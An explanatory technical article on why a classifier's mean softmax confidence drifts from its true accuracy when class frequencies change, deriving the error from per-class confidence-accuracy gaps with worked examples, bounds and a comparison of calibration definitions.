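# Why mean softmax confidence misjudges accuracy when class frequencies change: unequal accuracy and calibration across classes

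## Mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy, and what label shift is

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Its accuracy on a dataset is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which record the true class of each input, but these are often unavailable once a model is in use. A common substitute is the model's mean confidence, which requires only the model's outputs. Mean confidence matches accuracy if the model meets a certain condition on the new data, but a change in class frequencies alone can break that condition.

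### From softmax outputs to an accuracy estimate

For each input, a neural network with K classes computes K real numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest value, and that value, here 0.67, is its confidence in the prediction. The outputs are positive and sum to one, like probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

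Mean confidence is the average of these numbers over a dataset. If the model gives four inputs confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65, the mean is 0.80, so its estimated accuracy on such inputs is about 80%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first compare mean confidence with accuracy on labelled data, then compute mean confidence on unlabelled data and use it as an estimate of accuracy there. The labelled validation data are the *source data*, and the unlabelled data are the *target data*. Papers also call the estimate average confidence, or AC.

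People estimate accuracy from mean confidence because labels are late, expensive or missing. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's stock prices, which is easy to score because the true prices are known within a day. In many other uses, the correct answers arrive after a long delay or never. Li and colleagues discuss hospitals, where magnetic resonance images have no fixed scale of brightness. It is therefore often unclear whether a model still works at a hospital with different scanner settings, and that hospital may have no expert free to annotate its scans. Engineers used to watch the inputs for signs of drift in such cases. But Kivimäki and colleagues point out that inputs can drift without any loss of accuracy, and a false alarm leads to needless retraining,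 so an estimate of accuracy itself is more useful.

Mean confidence has had mixed results in experiments. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) compared it with true accuracy on a range of naturally shifted datasets and found that the confidences were higher than the accuracies. Most later papers treat it as a naive baseline for new methods to beat. Kivimäki and colleagues complained that none of these papers explained why the baseline should work at all, and set out to supply the theory.

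### Calibration, and when the estimate is right

The theory rests on calibration. Write S for the model's confidence and let C equal 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every value s,

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard illustration: if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. The probability in the formula is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so "calibrated" has a definite meaning only when that distribution is specified. A model can be calibrated on one distribution but not on another.

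A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, mention a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. If 60% of the data belong to class A, it predicts A with confidence 0.6 for every input and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

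No finite dataset can show whether the equation holds exactly at every s, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. With n predictions in B bins, of which bin b holds $n_b$, the expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence in one group of predictions can't cancel underconfidence in another, as it can in mean confidence. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.84, and the other half have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.66. The ECE is 0.06, but mean confidence and accuracy over the whole set are both 0.75. On any one dataset, the error of mean confidence is at most the ECE and can be much smaller.

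A simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows how much confidence can vary while predictions stay the same. It used 5,000 cases with two classes and drew the labels from the model's own probabilities, which makes the model calibrated by construction. Halving or doubling the logits doesn't change which class the model predicts, so accuracy was 0.769 in all three versions. The ECE, in a variant that bins the predicted probability of the positive class, was 0.106 with halved logits and 0.094 with doubled ones. Because of sampling noise, even the calibrated version had an ECE of 0.013 with ten bins and 0.019 with twenty, so a small ECE does not prove miscalibration.

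Kivimäki and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on the target distribution, its mean confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of its accuracy there. Unbiased means that the estimate is right on average over repeated samples; consistent means that it closes in on the true value as the sample grows. The proof is short. Let Q be the target distribution and $q(s)$ the density of confidence values under it. Bayes' rule gives

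$$Q(C = 1 \mid S = s) = \frac{q(s \mid C = 1)\, Q(C = 1)}{q(s)}$$

Calibration on the target allows us to replace the left side with s. Multiply both sides by $q(s)$:

$$s\, q(s) = q(s \mid C = 1)\, Q(C = 1)$$

Now integrate over s from 0 to 1. The left side becomes the expected confidence. On the right, the density $q(s \mid C = 1)$ integrates to one and leaves $Q(C = 1)$, the probability of a correct prediction, which is the accuracy. The two are therefore equal:

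$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S] = Q(C = 1)$$

A sample average has the same expectation as a single draw, so the estimate is unbiased. It is also consistent, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the average of n independent confidences has variance at most $1/(4n)$. With 100 inputs the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 0.05, and with 2,500 at most 0.01.

Every probability in this proof is a probability under Q. The proof depends on replacing $Q(C = 1 \mid S = s)$ with s, and calibration on the source data does not justify that step. Developers can check calibration on the source, where they have labels, but they can't check it on the target because they lack labels there, which is also why they use mean confidence.

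Kivimäki and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they built it into one of their experiments. They decided whether each simulated prediction was correct by a coin toss weighted with its confidence, so the predictions were calibrated by design. They drew confidences from one distribution with an accuracy of 89.7% and another with an accuracy of 83.8%, moving from the first to the second in steps of five percentage points and running 1,000 trials at each step. On average, mean confidence tracked the true accuracy throughout. The experiment confirms that the estimate works when confidences are calibrated, but it doesn't show how often they are.

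*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, applies the same averaging separately to the inputs that receive each verdict. It gives the same warning that, between recalibrations, calibration on current traffic is an assumption, and the identity does not protect against drift. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proves that, for classifiers with two classes, a procedure that could calibrate perfectly on any unlabelled dataset would also yield perfect estimates of accuracy, and vice versa. Assuming calibration on the target is therefore in effect assuming that the accuracy estimate is correct.

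### Label shift

The conclusions we can draw about calibration on the target depend on how the target differs from the source. If the two can differ in any way, the source data carry no information about the target, so we have to restrict how they differ. Label shift is one of the two usual restrictions.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces label shift with the example of a pneumonia outbreak. In August, a clinic trains a model to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed. The natural explanation is that pneumonia has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray.

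Label shift is this situation in general form. Write P for the source distribution, $p_y$ for the share of class y in the source data and $q_y$ for its share in the target data. Under label shift the class frequencies change, and the distribution of inputs x within each class stays the same:

$$q_y \neq p_y \ \text{ for some } y, \qquad Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y) \ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } y$$

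Lipton and colleagues call the second condition strong but reasonable where the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. It also covers the common practice in computer vision of training a model on balanced classes and then using it where some classes are rare. The condition fails if the outbreak brings a strain that looks different on an X-ray, or if the clinic buys a new scanner in December.

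The other usual restriction is *covariate shift*, under which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An epidemic changes $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of the others do. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then 0.9% when 0.1% of all patients have it, and 32% when 5% do.

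### What stays fixed within a class

Label shift is useful because of a lemma that Lipton and colleagues proved for a model's predictions. Moreo states it for any fixed function f of the input. If inputs within a class keep their distribution, so does anything computed from them:

$$Q\bigl(f(X) \in A \mid Y = y\bigr) = P\bigl(f(X) \in A \mid Y = y\bigr)$$

for every set A of possible outputs. The reason is almost immediate. The output lands in A exactly when the input lies in the set of inputs that f sends to A, and under label shift the probability of that set within class y is the same in source and target.

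If f is the predicted class, the model makes the same mistakes at the same rates on patients with pneumonia in January as in August. If f is the confidence, the distribution of confidences among those patients also stays the same. The lemma requires f to depend only on the single input. It therefore does not apply to a model that is retrained between August and January, or to one that normalises each input by the average of its batch, since the make-up of the batch changes with the class frequencies.

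Each entry $M_{jk}$ of the *confusion matrix* M is the share of examples of true class k that the model predicts as class j. The table shows an example from Baygin and colleagues with 100 positive and 900 negative cases. It gives the counts, followed by the entries of M in brackets.

| | Truly positive (100) | Truly negative (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 80 (0.80) | 90 (0.10) |
| Predicted negative | 20 (0.20) | 810 (0.90) |

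The diagonal entries are the *class accuracies*. The class accuracy $a_y$, which many papers call recall, is the share of class $y$ examples that the model classifies correctly. Here it is 0.80 for the positive class and 0.90 for the negative class. Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies weighted by class frequency: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89.

*Precision* is calculated along the rows instead, as the share of examples predicted as a class that belong to it. The model predicts "positive" 170 times and is right 80 times, so its precision for that class is 0.47.

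Under label shift the columns of M stay fixed, and with them the class accuracies. The mean confidence over examples truly of class y, $c_y$, stays fixed too, and so does its difference from the class accuracy, the class gap. Precision moves. On target data it equals

$$\text{precision}_j = \frac{q_j M_{jj}}{\sum_k q_k M_{jk}}$$

and the frequencies of all classes enter the denominator. Baygin and colleagues held the class accuracies of this example at 0.80 and 0.90 and made the positive class rarer. As its share fell from one half to one in a thousand, precision for that class dropped from 0.889 to 0.008. Overall accuracy rose at the same time, from 0.85 to 0.90, because the class the model handles better had come to dominate.

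The frequency of one class also affects the precision of another. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, models a change in class frequencies by multiplying a column of counts by a constant. In one example, the model predicts class x for 15 examples of x and 5 of y. Doubling the number of examples of y lowers precision for x from 0.75 to 0.60, although the examples of x are unchanged.

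Calibration, like precision, conditions on the model's output, because it concerns the share of predictions at a given confidence that are correct. The lemma covers only quantities that condition on the true class, so it does not apply to calibration. Baygin and colleagues therefore list ECE among the metrics that can change when only the class frequencies change.

If class A shrinks from 60% of the data to 40%, the constant predictor described earlier still reports a confidence of 0.6 on every input, but its accuracy falls to 0.4. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a less extreme case. They take the best possible classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves, then raise the share of class 1 from 50% to 80%. An input to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 for class 1 now belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8. Mean confidence still equals accuracy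 in this example because the two classes are mirror images of each other. The classifier is now underconfident when it predicts class 1 and overconfident when it predicts class 0, and these errors offset each other, so a share s of all predictions made with confidence s is still correct. Few real classes mirror each other like this, so calibration on the source data may not survive a change in class frequencies.

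## The error of mean confidence as a weighted sum over classes

Under label shift, the class accuracy $a_y$ and the class confidence $c_y$ keep their source values even when calibration fails on the target data, and only the class frequencies change. The error of mean confidence on any target can therefore be calculated from the class gaps, which developers can measure on labelled source data, and the target's class frequencies, which they usually don't know.

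### Three sums

Sort the target data by true class. A share $q_y$ belongs to class y, and under label shift the model gets a share $a_y$ of these right. Its accuracy on the target is therefore

$$Q(C = 1) = \sum_y q_y\, Q(C = 1 \mid Y = y) = \sum_y q_y\, a_y$$

The first equality holds for any dataset. The second is where label shift comes in, because it replaces the unknown class accuracy on the target with the one from the source. Mean confidence splits up in the same way:

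$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S] = \sum_y q_y\, \mathbb{E}_Q[S \mid Y = y] = \sum_y q_y\, c_y$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the error of mean confidence, written e(q) because it depends on the target only through the class frequencies:

$$e(q) = \sum_y q_y\,(c_y - a_y) = \sum_y q_y\, g_y$$

A positive error means that mean confidence overestimates accuracy. On a finite target sample, chance adds some noise to both quantities.

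We can check the formula with the constant predictor from the previous section, which is right on every example of class A and wrong on every example of class B. Its gaps are 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for A and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for B. When A falls to 40% of the data, the formula gives 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.2, which equals the confidence of 0.6 minus the accuracy of 0.4.

Researchers already use the sum for accuracy in other forms. In *LEAP*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) start from a table showing the share of source examples with each pair of predicted and true classes. They multiply each cell by $q_y/p_y$ for its true class, and the diagonal of the new table adds up to the target accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) expresses this identity as an average over the source examples, with each mistake weighted by $q_y/p_y$. Applying these weights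 to confidences instead of mistakes gives the sum for mean confidence.

The derivation still holds if the inputs within a class change, as long as the model's accuracy and mean confidence on that class do not, so it needs a weaker assumption than full label shift. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) study a similar condition, which requires only that a representation computed from the input, such as the contour of a handwritten digit, keeps its distribution within each class. Two collections of digits can look different as images and still have roughly the same contours. If a model's outputs depend only on such a representation, its class gaps stay fixed.

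Under label shift, a fixed model's mean confidence $c_y$ and accuracy $a_y$ within each class provably stay the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates similar within-class stability in a simulation of prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes meant to contain the true class 90% of the time. With a separate cut-off for each class, chosen on source examples of that class, coverage within each class stayed near 90% after the frequencies changed. The paper cautions that coverage over all classes together need not stay constant. Mean confidence and accuracy are also averages over all classes, so they can change even when every $c_y$ and $a_y$ stays the same.

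### The two-score example

A classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, is enough to show the error. Its score is the probability it gives to class 1. The score is 0.1 on 80% of source inputs and 0.9 on the other 20%. It is calibrated on the source because 10% of the inputs with score 0.1 belong to class 1, as do 90% of those with score 0.9. The counts for a thousand source inputs are as follows.

| | Truly class 1 (260) | Truly class 0 (740) |
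|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9, predicted class 1 (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Score 0.1, predicted class 0 (800) | 80 | 720 |

Class 1 makes up 26% of the source data, so $p_1 = 0.26$. The model correctly classifies 180 of the 260 examples in class 1, so $a_1 = 9/13$, or about 0.692. It correctly classifies 720 of the 740 examples in class 0, so $a_0 = 36/37$, or about 0.973.

A score of 0.1 for class 1 means 0.9 for class 0, so the confidence is 0.9 on every input. Both class confidences are therefore 0.9, and the gaps are

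$$g_1 = 0.9 - \tfrac{9}{13} \approx +0.208, \qquad g_0 = 0.9 - \tfrac{36}{37} \approx -0.073$$

The model is overconfident on class 1 and underconfident on class 0. On the source data, the two contributions are 0.26 × 0.208 = 0.054 and 0.74 × (−0.073) = −0.054. They add up to zero, so mean confidence equals accuracy, as it must for a calibrated model.

Now let class 1 become rarer or more common, with the inputs inside each class unchanged.

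| Share of class 1 in the target, $q_1$ | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.900 | −0.059 |
| 0.26 (as in the source) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.900 | +0.067 |
| 0.80 | 0.748 | 0.900 | +0.152 |

Mean confidence stays at 0.9 when class frequencies change, because every input gets a confidence of 0.9 regardless of class. At $q_1 = 0.8$, the model's accuracy is 75%, but the estimate is still 90%.

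In the same target, where $q_1 = 0.8$, predictions of class 1 are right 99% of the time, up from 90%, but predictions of class 0 are right only 44% of the time. Changes like these offset each other exactly in the bell-curve example of Podkopaev and Ramdas, because the classes there were mirror images. The classes here are not symmetric, and the losses outweigh the gains. The share of inputs that the model predicts as class 1 also rises from 20% to 56%. The unlabelled data therefore contain a sign that something has changed, but mean confidence does not use it.

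### How far the error can move

Developers can measure the error on the source data, $e(p)$, so what they can't see is how much it changes on the way to the target. Call this change the drift:

$$e(q) - e(p) = \sum_y (q_y - p_y)\, g_y$$

The differences $q_y - p_y$ sum to zero because both sets of frequencies sum to one, so adding the same constant to every gap doesn't change the drift. A model can therefore be overconfident by 30 points on every class and have no drift, while a model with a small average gap can have large drift.

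The drift is also a covariance. Write $w_y = q_y/p_y$ for the factor by which class y becomes more or less common, assuming that every class in the target also occurs in the source. Under the source frequencies the average of these weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w_Y] = \sum_y p_y\, \frac{q_y}{p_y} = 1$$

and the error on the target is $\sum_y p_y w_y g_y = \mathbb{E}_P[w_Y\, g_Y]$. The error on the source is $\mathbb{E}_P[g_Y]$, which can be multiplied by $\mathbb{E}_P[w_Y]$ without changing it. Hence

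$$e(q) - e(p) = \mathbb{E}_P[w_Y\, g_Y] - \mathbb{E}_P[w_Y]\,\mathbb{E}_P[g_Y] = \mathrm{Cov}_P(w_Y, g_Y)$$

Mean confidence becomes too optimistic when classes with larger gaps tend to grow, and too pessimistic when they tend to shrink. If the changes in class frequency are uncorrelated with the gaps, even a large shift leaves the error unchanged. Take three equally common classes with gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Moving 20% of the data from the first class to the second doesn't change the error, but moving 20% from the third class to the first raises it by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

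A bound on the drift needs only the size of the shift. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |q_y - p_y|$$

which is the share of the data that would have to change class to turn one set of frequencies into the other. The classes that grow gain a total share of d, and the classes that shrink lose the same total. The worst case is that all of the gain goes to the class with the largest gap and all of the loss comes from the class with the smallest, or the reverse. So

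$$|e(q) - e(p)| \le d\,(g_{\max} - g_{\min})$$

With two classes the bound is an equality. In the two-score example at $q_1 = 0.8$, d is 0.54 and the gaps differ by 0.281, so their product is the 0.152 in the table. With many classes the bound is likely to be pessimistic, partly because real shifts rarely move frequency only between the classes with the largest and smallest gaps. Noise loosens it further, because the largest and smallest of a hundred measured gaps will usually be further apart than the largest and smallest true ones, especially if some classes have only a handful of examples.

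Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a similar bound for accuracy itself. When the within-class behaviour stays fixed, source and target accuracy differ by at most 2d times the error rate of the worst class. For the two-score example at $q_1 = 0.8$, this bound is 0.332, while the actual change is 0.152. Applying the argument used above for the gaps to the class accuracies gives the bound $d\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$. This is at most half of their bound, because the range of the class accuracies can't exceed the worst class's error rate.

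Their theorem has a further term for targets on which the confusion matrix itself changes. Mean confidence needs one too. If $g'_y$ is the gap of class y on the target, the full change in error is

$$\sum_y (q_y - p_y)\, g_y + \sum_y q_y\,(g'_y - g_y)$$

Under label shift, the second sum is zero. A new scanner or blurred images can make it large, and measurements on the source data cannot bound its size.

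### Unequal accuracies and unequal gaps

Unequal class accuracies make accuracy depend on the class frequencies, but they do not cause the error by themselves. If the class confidences differ by the same amounts as the class accuracies, mean confidence changes as much as accuracy does. As an example, four models each have two classes, and class 1 makes up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. All four have an accuracy of 0.86 on the source.

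| Model | $a_0$, $a_1$ | $c_0$, $c_1$ | Source error | Target accuracy | Target mean confidence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.78 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Confidence tracks accuracy | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Unequal gaps, unequal accuracies | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.86 | +0.08 |
| Unequal gaps, equal accuracies | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 |

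If the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the same in every class, the estimate is off by that amount whatever the class frequencies. Developers can measure this error once on the source data and subtract it. If mean confidence equals accuracy in each class, the estimate needs no correction. When a change in class frequencies lowers accuracy by eight points, mean confidence also falls by eight points.

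For the other two models, mean confidence equals accuracy on the source data but not on the target. One model loses accuracy while its mean confidence stays the same. The other keeps its accuracy while its mean confidence drops by eight points, which would wrongly indicate a loss of accuracy. Unequal accuracies across classes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the error to drift. When class frequencies change, unequal accuracies can change overall accuracy, but the error changes only if the gap between confidence and accuracy differs across classes.

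If a model is calibrated on its source data, $\sum_y p_y g_y$ is zero, so the gaps can all be equal only if they are all zero, as they are for the mirror-image classes of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The error can be zero at all class frequencies only if every gap is zero, because the error on a target that consists only of class $y$ is $g_y$.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, ran an experiment on chest X-rays that shows how both accuracy and its estimates change with class frequencies. Their model detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which was present in 38% of the source images. They set the share of positive cases at levels from 5% to 95% and drew 50 samples of 1,000 test images at each level. The model's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases each stayed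 constant, as the lemma of Lipton and colleagues requires, while its overall accuracy changed.

Mean confidence was accurate only at the levels where the model's calibration error was low. Flühmann and colleagues also tested an estimator that subtracts the source error from mean confidence. Under label shift, the error left after this subtraction is exactly the drift, which with two classes is

$$(q_1 - p_1)(g_1 - g_0)$$

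a straight line through zero at the source frequency. Their estimate was indeed very close to the true accuracy at 38% and moved away from it on either side. Because they resampled images from a single test set, label shift held by construction. The experiment is good evidence of what a change in class frequencies does to these estimates, but it can't tell us how often hospitals differ in class frequencies alone.

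### Amplification and cancellation

A large gap in a rare class barely affects the source error. Suppose the model's gap on pneumonia patients is 0.4. In the clinic where 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, they contribute 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to the error. In January, when 5% have pneumonia, they contribute 0.02. The contribution grows by the factor $q_y/p_y$, which is 50 here. At a specialist ward where half of the patients have pneumonia, the contribution would be 0.2.

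The gap is also hard to measure while the class is rare. A validation set of 10,000 patients from August would contain about ten with pneumonia. The standard deviation of a class accuracy measured on ten examples can be as high as 0.16, so even developers who try to measure the gap will get only a rough estimate.

Li and colleagues tested an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on a version whose most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and left the validation data balanced. They then corrected the confidences with methods that apply the same adjustment to every class, and kept only the two rarest classes in the target data, which raised their share from a fifth to all of it. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 27.0 percentage points, or 21.7 when the methods had a separate parameter for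 each predicted class.

For comparison, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, tested four such single-adjustment methods on CIFAR-10 with the same training imbalance and all ten classes in the target. The methods missed by 4.6 to 10.8 points on average. The target images had synthetic corruptions, and the same corruptions may account for part of the 27 points. Still, the jump from around 7 points to 27 is hard to explain without the change in classes.

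The other reason source data can look reassuring is that the gaps for different classes can cancel. In the two-score example, the gaps of +0.208 and −0.073 are both substantial, yet their weighted sum is zero. The ECE is also zero, because it isn't computed separately for each true class. When class frequencies shift, the weights change and the gaps no longer cancel.

Correcting a model so that its mean confidence matches its accuracy on the source data makes the weighted sum of the gaps zero. Unless the gaps were equal to begin with, some are then positive and others negative. Li and colleagues saw something like this in both papers. A single adjustment for the whole dataset matched overall confidence to overall accuracy, but left the model overconfident when it predicted common classes and underconfident when it predicted rare ones.

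Those errors come from grouping examples by predicted class, so they differ from the gaps $g_y$ and can even have the opposite sign. A network trained on imbalanced classes often mistakes examples of rare classes for common ones but seldom does the reverse. When it predicts a rare class it is usually right, so it looks underconfident on those predictions. But it also misses many examples that truly belong to the rare class, often with high confidence in the wrong answer. In the two-score example at $q_1 = 0.5$, confidence is 0.90 in both groupings, but accuracy is 96% on predictions of class 1 and 69% on examples truly of class 1. Under label shift, only the comparison of confidence and accuracy by true class stays the same from one target to the next.

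### The lowest possible accuracy

Label shift does put a limit on how bad things can get. Target accuracy is a weighted average of the class accuracies, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member:

$$\sum_y q_y\, a_y \ge \min_y a_y$$

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) state this as a corollary in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* and note that accuracy reaches its minimum when every target example belongs to the class with the lowest recall. In the two-score example, that minimum is 0.692. The error of mean confidence must likewise lie between the smallest and largest gaps, which are −0.073 and +0.208 in this example.

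How useful the floor is depends on the model. It is zero for the constant predictor and often low for a model with hundreds of classes, because such a model often handles at least one of them badly. If developers of the two-score classifier are sure that class 1 will never exceed half of the target data, the floor rises from 0.692 to 0.833. Developers also need enough examples of the worst class to estimate its accuracy. With 20 examples and a true class accuracy of 0.69, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is about 0.10. The floor applies to expected accuracy, so accuracy on a small batch of target data can fall below it by chance.

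Zhang and colleagues use the floor to choose a confidence cut-off in a method for estimating class frequencies. If the lowest class accuracy is 0.7, they treat the most confident 70% of target predictions as correct, because they expect nearly all of them to be. The floor guarantees that about 70% of the predictions are right, but not that these are the most confident ones. In the two-score example, every prediction has the same confidence, so no cut-off could separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

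## Why a calibrated classifier still has class gaps

The two-score classifier is calibrated on its source data, yet its class gaps are +0.208 and −0.073. Calibration in this sense ignores which class the model predicts. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions that use more of the model's output, but a classifier that meets the strictest of them can still have class gaps, as can the best possible classifier.

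### Definitions of calibration

Write $f_k(X)$ for the softmax probability of class k, $f(X)$ for the whole list of K probabilities, and $\hat Y$ for the predicted class. The condition in the earlier sections is *confidence calibration*:

$$\Pr(Y = \hat Y \mid S) = S$$

Some papers, such as *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, call it top-class calibration.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that this condition is of little use to the person who receives a prediction. In their example, a model tells half of its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. It is right about disease 1 20% of the time and always right about disease 2. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so it is confidence calibrated, but 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. They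 propose *top-label calibration*, which requires the confidence to be right for each predicted class separately:

$$\Pr(Y = \hat Y \mid S, \hat Y) = S$$

Top-label calibration is a stronger condition than confidence calibration, because averaging it over the predicted classes gives confidence calibration. In the example, the ECE is 0, but computing it separately for each predicted class gives 0.4.

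*Class-wise calibration* covers the probabilities of all classes, including those that the model does not predict:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y = k \mid f_k(X)\bigr) = f_k(X) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

If the model gives 1,000 patients a 10% probability of pneumonia, about 100 of them should have it. *Full calibration*, also called canonical or strong calibration, requires the same given the entire list of probabilities:

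$$\Pr\bigl(Y = k \mid f(X)\bigr) = f_k(X) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Full calibration implies the other three, because each follows from it by averaging over some of the outputs. It is very hard to check because the number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes.

With two classes, a single number determines the whole output, so top-label, class-wise and full calibration are the same condition. With more classes, the conditions differ, and not every pair can be ranked by strength. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) describes confidence calibration as weaker than class-wise calibration, but the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that a classifier can, in rare cases, be class-wise calibrated without being confidence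 calibrated. One such classifier has three classes, and its outputs follow three equally common patterns. Within each pattern, every class takes each position equally often.

| Pattern | Model's probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

When the model gives a class a probability of 0.4, the true probability is 0.5 in pattern A and 0.3 in pattern B, which average to 0.4. The true probabilities also average to the predicted ones at 0.3 and 0.1, so the model is class-wise calibrated. But it makes predictions with confidence 0.4 only in pattern A, where it is right half of the time. Its mean confidence is 0.50 and its accuracy is 0.533, so class-wise calibration does not guarantee that mean confidence matches accuracy, even on the source data.

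The name "class-wise" can also mislead. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) uses it both for the condition above and for a procedure that fits a separate correction to each predicted class. Neither sense refers to grouping examples by their true class.

### What the definitions condition on

In all four formulas, everything to the right of the bar comes from the model's output. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows this in another way. It treats the definitions as special cases of one requirement, that the differences between labels and predicted probabilities average to zero under certain weights, and those weights depend only on the predicted probabilities. A class gap conditions on the label instead:

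$$g_y = \mathbb{E}[S - C \mid Y = y]$$

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on ten of them. The forecasts are calibrated over the 100 days. On the ten rainy days, however, the forecaster was 90% confident of dry weather and always wrong, which looks like overconfidence. On the 90 dry days, the forecaster was just as confident and always right, which looks like underconfidence. Sorting a classifier's inputs by true class has the same effect, because it separates the model's mistakes from its successes using information that the model didn't have.

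### The gap of a calibrated classifier with two classes

The gaps are easy to calculate for two classes. Let η be a calibrated score for class 1, meaning that a fraction η of the inputs with that score belong to class 1. The model predicts class 1 with confidence η when η is above ½, and class 0 with confidence 1 − η when η is below ½.

Take the inputs with some score η below ½. A share η of them belongs to class 1, and the model gets all of these wrong with confidence 1 − η. They add η(1 − η) to the total of confidence minus correctness for class 1. For a score above ½, the model gets the share η right with confidence η, which adds η(η − 1), or −η(1 − η). Averaging over all inputs gives

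$$p_1 g_1 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta < \tfrac12\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta > \tfrac12\bigr]$$

where the condition after the semicolon means that all other inputs count as zero. For class 0, the share is 1 − η and the signs change places. Below ½ the model is right, which adds (1 − η)(1 − η − 1) = −η(1 − η), and above ½ it is wrong with confidence η, which adds η(1 − η). Therefore

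$$p_0 g_0 = -\,p_1 g_1$$

For the two-score example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.072 − 0.018 = 0.054. Dividing 0.054 by $p_1$ and −0.054 by $p_0$ gives the two gaps found earlier.

Both terms count mistakes, weighted by the model's confidence. For scores below ½, the mistakes are examples of class 1 that the model misses, and for scores above ½, they are examples of class 0 that it assigns to class 1. In a thousand examples, the two-score model misses 80 of class 1 and wrongly assigns 20 of class 0 to class 1, all with confidence 0.9, and 0.9 × (0.080 − 0.020) is again 0.054. A class therefore has a positive gap if the model misses it more often, or more confidently, than it wrongly predicts that class.

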